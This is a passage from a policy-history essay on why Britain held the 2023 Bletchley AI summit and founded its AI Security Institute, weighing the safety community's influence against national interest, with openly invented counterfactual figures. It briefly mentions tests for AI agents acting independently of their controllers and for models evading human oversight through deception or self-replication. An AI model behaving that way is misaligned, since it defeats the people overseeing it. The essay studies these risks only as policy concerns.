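But Miotti was right that the groups closest to ministers had the more modest demands. CLTR and GovAI helped write a paper that reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, while Conjecture wanted a ban above a fixed limit. Closeness to the companies could have made CLTR and GovAI more cautious. Or ministers who had already decided against new laws may have preferred advisers whose proposals didn't require any. In that case the groups had access because their demands were modest, and the companies need not have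 captured anyone.

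## British national interest as a rival explanation

British ministers had reasons to want an AI summit and an AI institute that did not depend on safety advocates. After leaving the European Union, Britain could write its own technology rules, and successive governments hoped to use that freedom to find a role between the United States and the EU. Ritchie and colleagues quote a technology secretary who in 2021 called Brexit "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". That year's AI strategy aimed to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and Michelle Donelan returned to the phrase in her foreword to the March 2023 white paper.

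Britain also had strengths in AI. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and the government ranked the country third in the world, behind the United States and China. Productivity was growing slowly, so ministers were looking for any industry that might attract investment. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023), written for the Institute for Government think tank, suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy. That would explain why he rushed to hold an international summit before Britain had settled its own regulatory policy.

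On this account, ministers wanted the policy for other reasons, and the safety community supplied some useful language for it. Gill did not go that far, and thought people should take Sunak at his word about the risks because an AI summit was unlikely to win many votes. This is a good answer to the charge of electioneering, but it doesn't rule out that Sunak wanted the summit as a legacy, even if voters ignored it.

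### The summit that Britain did not hold in 2019

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed an AI summit in London and made almost the whole national-interest case for one. Its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, said Britain had a unique opportunity to lead other countries on the ethical development of AI, according to *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (UK Parliament, 2018). The committee also thought a strong position in AI could boost the economy for years. It wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to meet by the end of 2019, on as equal a footing as possible, and agree a common framework for developing and using AI ethically.

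In its reply, the UK Government said it was making Britain a global leader in AI, and cited several new public bodies and up to £950 million of support for the industry. The reply did not mention the summit. Boris Johnson was just as ambitious in 2019, when he asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators" and called Britain a global leader in responsible technology. Ritchie and colleagues note that this did not immediately lead to any policy.

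Ambition of this kind hardly changed between 2018 and 2023, so on its own it is a poor explanation for the summit's timing. The release of ChatGPT could explain the timing, because it probably made many foreign leaders willing to attend a summit that would have interested few of them in 2019. But if the government had simply revived the Lords' proposal for a summit on ethics, the summit would have covered bias, privacy and the uses of AI rather than frontier risk.

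### Selling Britain in June 2023

When ministers announced the summit on 7 June, they also advertised the country. They mentioned that its AI industry employed 50,000 people, that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices, and that the American firm Palantir had chosen Britain as its European base for AI development.

Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told technology founders that growth was one of his five priorities. He opened with Britain's strengths as a place to start and fund technology companies, and briefly mentioned its tax, visa and stock-market rules. He introduced the risks by saying that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", and said he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. His government had decided in March not to pass new AI laws, so he was probably bidding to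 host international institutions. TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame* described him as "seemingly increasingly desperate" for good news.

Sunak also said that, with £100 million for the Taskforce, Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. He achieved this lead by relabelling April's mainly industrial budget as safety spending, as one would expect from a government interested in prestige.

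President Biden's backing helped to make the summit credible, but it is weak evidence of Sunak's motives, because he would have sought American support whether he wanted status or feared AI. The government announced the summit before the two men met in Washington, and promised only that they would take "a coordinated approach" to new technology. Sunak's recollection that Biden offered to send the vice-president also needs some qualification, since Kamala Harris confirmed her attendance only on 26 October, according to Gill.

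The government named Bletchley Park as the venue on 24 August, in a press release that Bletchley Park (2023) reproduced. Sunak later said the site showed Britain's heritage in computing and attracted technologists, who could see Alan Turing's notes and the codebreaking machines. The choice is consistent with a wish to display national achievement. But ministers announced the venue eleven weeks after they announced the summit's subject, so the choice is better evidence of how they presented the summit than of why they held it.

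### What each motive would have produced alone

If ministers had wanted only prestige and growth, we would expect a broad, business-friendly summit that emphasised opportunity, and public money for British models. If they had cared only about national security, we would expect tests of whether models could help with hacking or weapons, shared with close allies but otherwise mostly kept secret. If they had been driven by fear of losing control of AI, they would have tested whether models can deceive people or act independently, and would have had strong reasons to involve China and to restrict companies by law.

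| What happened in 2023 | Expected from prestige and growth? | Expected from national security? | Expected from fear of losing control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summit of leaders and company heads | Yes | Possibly, though allies could have met quietly | Yes |
| £100 million for an AI taskforce | Yes, for British models and adoption | Yes, for testing | Yes, for testing and research |
| Government tests of models before release | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
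| Loss of control among the first areas for tests | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| An invitation to China | Unclear | Unlikely | Yes |
| No new law | Yes | Unclear | No |

The first months after ChatGPT's release give some idea of what national ambition produced before Britain turned to frontier risk. In December 2022, the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, wrote to the science minister asking for a plan to secure an advantage in large language models. *AI Council*, a web page by the Cambridge research group ML@CL, gives the date. In a memo, the AI Council argued that investing in a "national and sovereign" model would leave Britain less vulnerable if the technology developed quickly.

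The Taskforce that ministers announced in March had a similar purpose. Tech Monitor reported that its first job was to present a mission focused on "advancing the UK's AI capability". According to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities*, ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. When the £100 million followed in April, Pieters (2023) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, that the main motive appeared to be economic growth.

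So ambition and ChatGPT together had produced an industrial policy by late April. The comparison is imperfect, because safety organisations were already advising officials and ministers also talked about safety. UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* quotes a statement in which ministers called the safety and reliability of AI systems "the greatest capability we can develop", because the public and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it. Ministers pursuing the national interest therefore had a commercial reason to care about safety.

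The summit was as friendly to business as the rival account predicts. Companies accepted no legal duties, and ministers told Parliament that one of the summit's five official aims was to "showcase" how safe AI could be used for good. But the summit was not broad, and Gill reported criticism of its narrow guest list and its "doom-laden" focus on hypothetical risks.

This focus also caused Sunak some embarrassment. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought Sunak had struggled to balance warnings about a remote existential threat with a positive message about AI. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he cited a headline that mocked the prime minister for telling people not to be alarmist while comparing AI to nuclear war. A leader who wanted only praise could have avoided this by choosing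 the Lords' theme. Sunak may instead have thought that a frightening subject would attract more leaders and media coverage. That could explain a speech about extinction, but not why government researchers worked on the autonomy of AI agents and presented the results in closed sessions.

### Was safety the only role left?

Supporters of the rival account can answer that Britain chose frontier safety because other countries had already taken the other areas of AI policy. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Matt Clifford, Sunak's negotiator, telling MPs a week after the summit that the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were already discussing AI, but that none of them had put safety at the centre. Emran Mian, the DSIT official responsible for digital technologies, told the same hearing that existing regulators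 could deal with many of the harms from using AI and that the gap was "on the safety side".

The cost of building AI models also fits the national-interest explanation. Clifford repeated a rumour that OpenAI had spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models of 2024, or $600 million to $6 billion per model. The Taskforce's £100 million, about $125 million at the time, could not have kept a British model competitive for long, but spending it on safety put Britain ahead of every other government.

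The national-interest argument is strong, and it probably explains why safety appealed so much to ministers once somebody had suggested it. However, leading the world's response to a danger brings prestige only if other governments believe the danger is real. If scientists and company heads had not been warning about catastrophe in 2023, Sunak's offer would have seemed eccentric. Britain had this opportunity partly because the safety community had spent years on a subject that most governments neglected.

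Britain had other inexpensive options. The government had already launched an AI Standards Hub and had plans for a British industry that would check AI products for buyers. Ministers could have built a summit around technical standards and certification, which would have suited exporters without alarming anyone.

### The invitation to China

Inviting China to the summit is hard to explain as a search for easy prestige. Sunak said on the Tools and Weapons podcast that leaving China out would have been "the path of least resistance", because relations were already tense and few people would have objected. He discussed the question with President Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. He argued that China was the other superpower developing AI, that the technology crossed borders, and that Chinese leaders would have similar fears. Martin called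 the invitation "a very big call" and presumed that Sunak had needed American consent.

Inviting China to such a meeting could do little for British growth. Clifford told MPs that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and that Western AI companies did not serve customers inside it. The invitation also risked annoying the Americans, whose government and companies Sunak was courting. Inviting China makes more sense if Sunak thought a dangerous model could cause harm no matter where it was built.

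But prestige could also have been a reason, because getting both Washington and Beijing to endorse a text is a rare diplomatic achievement. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), ministers boasted that the governments behind the Bletchley Declaration represented a majority of the world's population, which they could not have said without China.

The organisers also limited the political damage from including China. China joined the first day's discussions and a meeting of ministers on the second day, which led to the international scientific report. But Sunak chaired a separate session on testing for the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the companies. Clifford said the organisers had always planned it this way and that there had been no disagreement with Beijing. Soon after the summit, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak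 had got through the controversy unharmed.

The invitation therefore suggests that Sunak wanted more than new investment, but it is weak evidence that safety advocates influenced him. The Future of Life Institute had asked him to invite China, but people outside the AI safety community also thought inviting China was sensible. Martin, for example, considers the existential threat probably remote, but argued that no set of rules could properly be called global without China's signature.

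### A testing body for reasons of security

National security, as distinct from prestige, could have led to something like AISI without the safety community. Clifford made the case for government testing to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee largely on security grounds. He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in testing GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. But he said private companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and that competition would now push them to release models sooner. An official could accept both points and still think it absurd that an AI might escape human control.

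The companies' promise at the summit also concerned security. Nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the French start-up Mistral, agreed to work with governments on testing new models for the most extreme risks, with national security agencies taking part. Sunak said in 2026 that he had not fully appreciated the scale of hostile cyber activity until he became prime minister. He wanted government bodies to do the testing partly because they could draw on what the security and defence services knew.

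Security concerns could have led Britain to create a testing body, but there is less evidence that the security services took the initiative in the spring of 2023. Ministers announced the Taskforce that March in an update to their foreign and security strategy, so security officials had an early opportunity to give it a testing role, but its published mission was British capability. The director of GCHQ joined the Taskforce's advisory board only after the change of policy. None of the accounts of Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives credits the intelligence services with proposing a testing body, though they may have done so privately, since they seldom publicise their advice.

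A body founded for security reasons would also have had different priorities. Martin calls himself a "securo-pragmatist", someone who sees AI safety as a series of manageable and largely separate problems. He recalls that governments once worried about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind large-scale data theft and extortion. An official with his views might have tested whether models could help with hacking or biological weapons, made developers liable for insecure systems, and monitored the risk of losing control of AI only lightly.

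AISI also named loss of control as one of its first four areas for testing, and Mian told MPs that the researchers' early work had already informed a summit discussion of whether AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them. Security concerns explain AISI's cyber and biological work well, but not its work on loss of control.

### Ambition and content

Sunak could want growth, a legacy and protection from dangerous AI at the same time. National interest may explain why he was willing to act quickly and devote so much of his own time to the issue, while warnings about frontier AI explain what he acted on. Earlier events fit this explanation. In 2018 ministers had the ambition and a proposal for a summit, but they had no pressing subject and did nothing with the proposal. Their 2021 AI strategy included the safety community's subject, but they gave it no money. By June 2023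 they had both the ambition and the subject, and ChatGPT had made other governments interested.

The division is approximate, because national interest also affected the content. Sunak says he wanted testing before release but no new laws, to avoid holding back innovation. The warnings also probably made him more willing to act, since he would have had less reason to hurry if nobody had told him that AI was improving faster than expected.

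If the ambition and the warnings were both necessary, evidence for one does not count against the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a summit on frontier risk in 2023 would have had a 20% chance of happening with only the ambition, and the same chance with only the warnings. By the earlier measure, 1 − *p*, each contributed about 80%. Evidence that Sunak wanted a legacy would reduce the advocates' share only if he would probably have held the same kind of summit without them.

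That depends on who else could have supplied the content. The company heads could have warned Sunak about severe risk, as he says they did, and security officials could have proposed tests for hacking and biological weapons. Far fewer people outside the safety community could have designed tests for loss of control or would have thought to ask for them.

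## What other governments did, and what Britain might have done

Every government saw ChatGPT and could read the same two open letters in the spring of 2023. Several leaders also met the chief executives who met Sunak. Sam Altman met Fumio Kishida in Tokyo in April and Emmanuel Macron in Paris in May, and Vice-President Harris met Altman and Dario Amodei at the White House on 4 May, almost three weeks before the Downing Street meeting. If these events were enough to produce a summit on frontier risk and a state testing body, other governments should have taken similar steps at about the same time. None had publicly done so when Sunak announced his summit in June.

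### Different responses to the same events

The European Union was already writing a law, the AI Act. In late 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, member governments proposed extending some of the draft's requirements to "general-purpose AI systems", according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels. The European Parliament added such systems to its own text in June 2023. Negotiators then created a category of models with systemic risk, as Ritchie and colleagues describe, which at first meant models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Only a handful would have qualified. This category is close to what Britain called frontier AI, but the EU attached legal duties to it.

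Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, also cited the extinction statement in her annual address in September 2023, when she proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). She took the warning seriously but kept her existing policy.

France, by contrast, joined Germany and Italy in November in proposing to exempt foundation models from the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) presumed that they wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The institute was campaigning against the proposal, but its guess is plausible. The three governments did not get the exemption.

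Yoshua Bengio, who worked in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had made his name in Toronto, were the two most famous scientists to raise the alarm in 2023. Yet Canada's government, which published a voluntary code for generative AI that September, did not announce money for a safety institute until April 2024. Having famous and worried scientists at home was evidently not enough to produce an institute quickly.

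As chair of the G7, Japan started the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies two days before the Bletchley summit. Japan founded its own AI safety institute in February 2024. Singapore gave that role to its Digital Trust Centre, which had existed since 2022. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the budgets of these bodies where they are known.

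| Government | Main response in 2023 | Testing body, with known funding | Safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary promises from companies, then a broad executive order | Institute announced in November 2023; $10 million | Large and rich |
| European Union | General-purpose models added to the AI Act | AI Office, early 2024; €46.5 million to set up | Active in lobbying on the Act |
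| France | Attempt to exempt foundation models | AI Evaluation Center, 2024 | Small |
| Canada | Voluntary code | Institute announced in April 2024; C$50 million | Few organisations, two famous scientists |
| Japan | G7 code of conduct | Institute, February 2024 | Small |
| Singapore | Agreement to work with AISI | Existing centre given the role in May 2024; $37 million in 2022 | Small |

The last column is a rough judgement, because nobody has measured these communities in a consistent way.

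Britain's £100 million was worth more than twelve times the American institute's budget. Other governments copied the idea of an institute but spent far less on it. Ministers had set aside the British money for a mostly industrial purpose, so the safety community probably deserves little credit for AISI's size.

### More safety money in Washington, and a broader policy

The United States had more AI safety advocates than Britain, so it cannot show what a government does without them. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to one research centre at Georgetown University, and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation,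 in April and May 2023 alone. The British groups operated on a few million dollars a year. On 19 April, five days before Britain announced its Taskforce, a RAND researcher circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI that he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staffers.

RAND may also have helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) said in a letter to Jason Matheny, RAND's president, that Matheny had openly admitted helping the White House to draft it. The letter also cites a Politico report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on the safety of advanced models. A RAND spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions.

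The letter is a partisan attack that accuses the administration of using AI policy to censor Americans, so its claim of an "outsized role" deserves some scepticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* also makes the fair point that officials with ties to a think tank did not necessarily get their opinions from it. Still, there is no evidence this direct on the British record. CLTR presented a paper at No 10, but no one has shown that a safety organisation drafted a text that British ministers then issued.

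American safety advocates had all this support and got a different result. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) contrasted the White House's attention to tangible problems with Sunak's "doomsday scenarios". On the day the summit opened, Harris gave a speech in London asking the world to address the "full spectrum" of AI risks (White House's *ICYMI*). Her office had also helped get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley.

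But Biden also required companies to report training runs and safety tests for models more advanced than any that then existed. Sunak had refused to impose legal duties of this sort. American advocates won a firmer rule than their British counterparts, but had to share the agenda with other causes. This may be partly because people with other priorities were also well placed in Washington. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who dismissed the focus on catastrophe as "speculative science fiction", had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the year before.

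So the strength of a country's safety community does not predict what its government will do. The leader's available powers and who else is involved in the decision seem to matter at least as much.

### When did the American institute begin?

Sunak announced AISI on 26 October 2023, and on 1 November, at Bletchley, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports that, according to a British official, Washington had told London of its plan months earlier and the two sides had agreed on the timing. If so, the American institute was not a response to Sunak's announcement.

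If "months" means at least two, the Americans had a plan by early September. That is well before Sunak's announcement, but it could easily be after 18 June, when Britain publicly turned its Taskforce towards safety research. The official had a reason to stress coordination, since commentators were saying that the Americans had upstaged the prime minister. The available dates fit either an independent American idea or a response to the Taskforce.

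Raimondo placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and said it would build on NIST's long history of producing definitions and frameworks (US Department of Commerce). Its tasks included developing standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content (US Department of Commerce (2023)). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House National Economic Council, where she had worked on the executive order, she said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. By early 2024, Paul Christiano, whom Britain had appointed to its Taskforce's advisory board, was due to take a job at the institute, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

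The American institute is poor evidence that a testing body would have been created without the safety community. Safety advocates were active in Washington, RAND contributed to the related executive order, and the institute may have been modelled on Britain's.

### Why the later institutes are weak evidence

The institutes that came after Bletchley are even weaker evidence of what Britain would have done without an example to follow. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process "heavily influenced" the American and Japanese institutes, although they don't try to explain why such bodies emerged. By late 2025, Rachovitsa counted seven besides Britain's: those of the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. If these seven copied Britain, they show that the British example was attractive, not that every serious government was going to found an institute.

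The international network of institutes also grew out of the summits. At Bletchley, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for an international AI safety network, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Raimondo announced one during the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST. The United States then participated less in the network. Rachovitsa reports that it missed the second and third joint testing exercises, and that the other members rejected an Anglo-American proposal to drop "safety" from the network's name.

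Only what governments did before Bletchley can count as independent evidence, and there are few such cases. If each of the other five governments, excluding the United States, had a 30% chance of founding a frontier testing body by November 2023, there would still be about a 17% chance that none of them did (0.7 to the fifth power). If each had only a 10% chance, that figure would be 59%. The actual outcome, in which none did, is therefore about three and a half times as likely under the lower figure, but it does not rule out the higher one. France is also a member of the EU, so five overstates the number of independent cases.

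The countries also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of their safety communities. Britain had left the EU and was looking for a role, had Google DeepMind in its capital, and had already set aside £100 million. Places with strong safety communities also tend to have leading AI companies, so a link between safety advocates and government testing might be due to the companies instead. Britain's offer to take the lead could also have made other governments less eager to start their own initiatives that summer.

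The comparison supports the conclusion that ChatGPT, two open letters and a meeting with Sam Altman were not enough by themselves to make a government do what Britain did. Something particular to Britain was also needed, and the safety community is one of several candidates.

### A taskforce for growth only

The simplest alternative is that Britain would have carried on with the industrial plan of April 2023 and founded no testing body.

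Ministers could have spent the Taskforce's £100 million on British AI capability without making a new decision. France shows the risk of doing so. Its government had a national AI company, Mistral, to promote, which gave it a reason to play down the dangers of models like Mistral's. Britain had no equivalent company in 2023, but a Taskforce that spent its money this way would have been looking for one.

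However, officials would have discovered within a year or so that the money was too little to keep a British model competitive, and the Taskforce would then have needed another purpose. By then the White House had got companies to promise outside testing of their models, and the G7 had its code of conduct. British ministers would have heard about testing from their allies even if nobody in Britain had mentioned it. A taskforce concerned only with growth is quite likely to have lasted through 2023, but much less likely to have lasted three years.

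### A broad summit, or none

Britain might also have held a summit on AI in general, covering bias, jobs, privacy and economic opportunity, with frontier risk as one session among many. The Lords had proposed something like it in 2018. Harris's speech and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) suggest that the Americans would have preferred such a summit in 2023. The *Fact Sheet* listed transparency, privacy, accountability and consumer protection among the aims of her international work.

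But a broad summit would have competed with many other forums. When Britain announced its summit in June, some critics complained that it added another process to a crowded field, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of the G7 and other forums. On his account, the narrow subject was part of what made the summit worth holding. A summit on AI ethics in November 2023 would have repeated what the G7 had agreed that same week.

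Even the summit that took place came close to disappointing its hosts. Biden stayed away, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader besides Sunak who came. Gill thought that two weeks beforehand the eventual results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". With a more familiar theme, fewer ministers and company heads might have come. So the realistic alternative to Bletchley may have been a little-remembered ministerial conference, or no summit at all. This assumes that nobody else would have suggested frontier risk as a subject that no other government had taken up.

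### A testing body inside an existing one

Britain could have tested models without founding a new institute. GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre could have examined whether models helped hackers. Ministers could have given a wider programme to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, much as Raimondo used NIST.

Other governments more often gave the work to an existing body. The Americans put their institute inside an existing agency and gave it around a dozen staff, and Singapore added the work to a centre it already had. Araujo and colleagues record the criticism that safety institutes can duplicate the work of existing bodies, such as standards bodies, and a British Treasury official could have made the same objection. Britain might also have created an institute later. By the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, even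 a prime minister with no interest in runaway AI would have wanted someone in government to examine new models.

However, no existing British body had many people who could test a frontier model, and civil service pay would have made it hard to hire more. The companies also promised early access because of the prime minister's personal dealings with their heads, and the Turing Institute would have been very unlikely to get the same promise by writing to them. A unit inside GCHQ would have had the standing to get it, but would have published much less, leaving other governments little to copy. That would have mattered if, as Araujo and colleagues think, the British process shaped the American and Japanese institutes.

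A smaller or later body still looks the most plausible of the four alternatives, perhaps set up after the Taskforce had spent a year or two working mainly on growth. Ministers would not have needed unusual foresight to choose it, and it fits how governments normally handle a new technical problem.

### Much the same result

The last possibility is that Sunak would have held the same summit and founded the same institute anyway. The best evidence for this is his own account of the meeting with the company heads. Newspapers would have covered Hinton's resignation in any case. If the Americans planned their institute independently, two governments reached a similar idea within months of each other, which suggests that the idea was already circulating.

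The safety community helped to bring about Britain's turn. Without what advocates did in 2023, there would have been no extinction statement or pause letter. Dragoş Tudorache, who helped to lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told ITPro Today that Sunak only began to sound the alarm in earnest after the March letter, and that until then "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain. Tudorache was defending a rival approach, and his claim is weakened by the Taskforce's aims, which were still mostly industrial in late April. Even so, his remark shows why it is hard to separate the safety community's influence from that of the company heads and pioneers who feature in Sunak's accounts of 2023. Several of them had signed statements that safety organisations wrote and circulated.

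Without safety researchers, a government might still have created an institute with the same name and budget, but it probably would not have had the same research programme by November 2023.

### Putting numbers on it

No funder, evaluator or forum author appears to have published a numerical estimate of how much the safety community's input changed the British outcome, though the community likes to quantify its charity. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), a thread that asks whether AI safety has an equivalent of the charity evaluator GiveWell, one contributor wrote that nobody had made such estimates for AI safety work. Another pointed to evaluations by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, and the first contributor withdrew the claim. One of the linked evaluations concerns CSER, but none deals with the events of 2023.

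The nearest British example is the lobbying of Parliament by the campaign group ControlAI, which lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* judges to be among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British history. That campaign began in December 2024, too late to have affected Bletchley or the founding of AISI. The post discloses that its two authors belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI.

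A simple calculation shows what an estimate for AISI would need. All the probabilities here are invented for illustration. Take the 36 months after AISI's founding, and imagine Britain without the safety community's input. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it founds the same institute at the same time, a 40% chance that it founds one 18 months later, and a 30% chance that it founds none in the period. Call each month in which Britain has an institute that it would otherwise have lacked an institute-month. The expected gain is then

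0.4 × 18 + 0.3 × 36 = 18 institute-months.

Someone who thinks Britain would have set up the institute anyway might put the chances at 60%, 30% and 10%. The gain then falls to 0.3 × 18 + 0.1 × 36 = 9.

Most of the difference between the two results comes from the chance of no institute at all. Cutting that chance from 30% to 10% lowers the gain by 7.2 institute-months, while the lower chance of a delay lowers it by only 1.8. The chance of no institute also makes the gain depend on the period chosen. Over 60 months, the first set of chances would give a gain of 25.2 institute-months, because the extra months add to the gain if Britain would have had no institute, but not if the institute would only have been late.

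A 30% chance of no institute looks too high. The 36 months run to November 2026, so Britain would have had to go without any body for testing models even after Mythos. A fairer version of the first estimate might keep the 30% chance of the same institute but make a delay much more likely than no institute at all.

| Assumptions | Same time | 18 months later | None | Gain in institute-months | Gain if any alternative were half as good |
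|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates mattered a lot | 30% | 40% | 30% | 18 | 27 |
| Institute mostly coming anyway | 60% | 30% | 10% | 9 | 22.5 |
| Delay likelier than absence | 30% | 60% | 10% | 14.4 | 25.2 |

The last column drops the assumption that any British institute would have been as good as AISI, and instead counts each month of an institute without the community's researchers as half a month of the real one. The gain rises in every row. It rises most, from 9 to 22.5, for the person who thought an institute was coming anyway. The three estimates are then fairly close together. So whether Britain would have founded an institute may matter less than who would have worked there, and the evidence for the community's influence is stronger on staffing.

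"Half as good" is a guess, and some people would choose a very different number. An official who cares only about cyberattacks might think a GCHQ unit would have done better than AISI. Someone worried mainly about loss of control might think that unit would have been only a tenth as good.

The summit was a single event, so it cannot be measured in institute-months. Whether a summit took place and whether it focused on frontier risk also require separate estimates. The earlier invented figure was a 70% chance of some AI summit by the end of 2024 without the community. If one in five such summits would have focused on frontier risk, the chance of a frontier summit without the community was 14%. The community's contribution was then 86% for a frontier summit and 30% for any summit. But if White is right that Sunak needed a subject other forums had left alone, Britain would have been less likely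 to hold any summit without the frontier theme, and 70% is too high.

The estimates of the community's contribution to the summit and to the institute also overlap, so adding them together would count part of it twice. The summit gave the Taskforce a deadline and companies a reason to cooperate, and the prospect of a testing body gave the government something to announce at the summit.

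## How the later summits moved away from frontier risk

Governments have continued the summits that Sunak started, but the declaration from the fourth, in New Delhi, did not contain the words "safety" or "risk". They had already dropped "safety" from the title by the second summit. Britain held the AI Safety Summit, South Korea the AI Seoul Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit.

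| Summit | Main texts and signatories | Notable absences | Severe risk | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Joint research and another summit; companies accept government testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 countries and the EU | China | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | 16 companies to publish safety frameworks; ministers to propose risk thresholds |
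| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Britain and the United States | Nothing specific | A public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No major AI power | Nothing | Voluntary charters and platforms for sharing AI |

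### Seoul went further than Bletchley

On 21 May 2024, leaders signed the Seoul Declaration, calling safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The next day, a larger group of ministers issued a longer statement. Both texts appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The ministers were more specific about severe risk than their governments had been at Bletchley. They recognised that a frontier model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and that it might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation". This came close to the clause about influence-seeking systems that had been dropped from the Bletchley Declaration. ARC Evals had been testing models for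 the ability to copy themselves and adapt, so the phrase probably came from the safety community's research, perhaps by way of AISI.

China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join the ministers' statement. Its representatives attended the ministers' session, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), and the British government praised their engagement. It is unclear whether China objected to the stronger wording or to something else.

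The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would work out together where risks became severe.

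Sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before. They included Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, as well as the main American developers. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to assess its frontier models before release, define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached or passed that level. If precautions could not keep the risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy" the model at all. Before the Paris summit, each company would publish a framework setting this out.

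On paper, this is a much stronger promise than the offer of model access that Sunak had obtained in 2023, because it includes a condition for stopping. But the companies would choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and nobody could penalise a company that ignored its framework. Companies could also revise their approach, provided they explained the change publicly.

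### What became of the Seoul promises

METR, the testing organisation that began as ARC Evals, lists the companies' frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list showed that ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published one, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

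Four more companies had joined the commitments by the Paris summit. The British government made the last additions to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the summit. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks, and only Nvidia's was new since March. METR still listed all three Chinese signatories as having published none.

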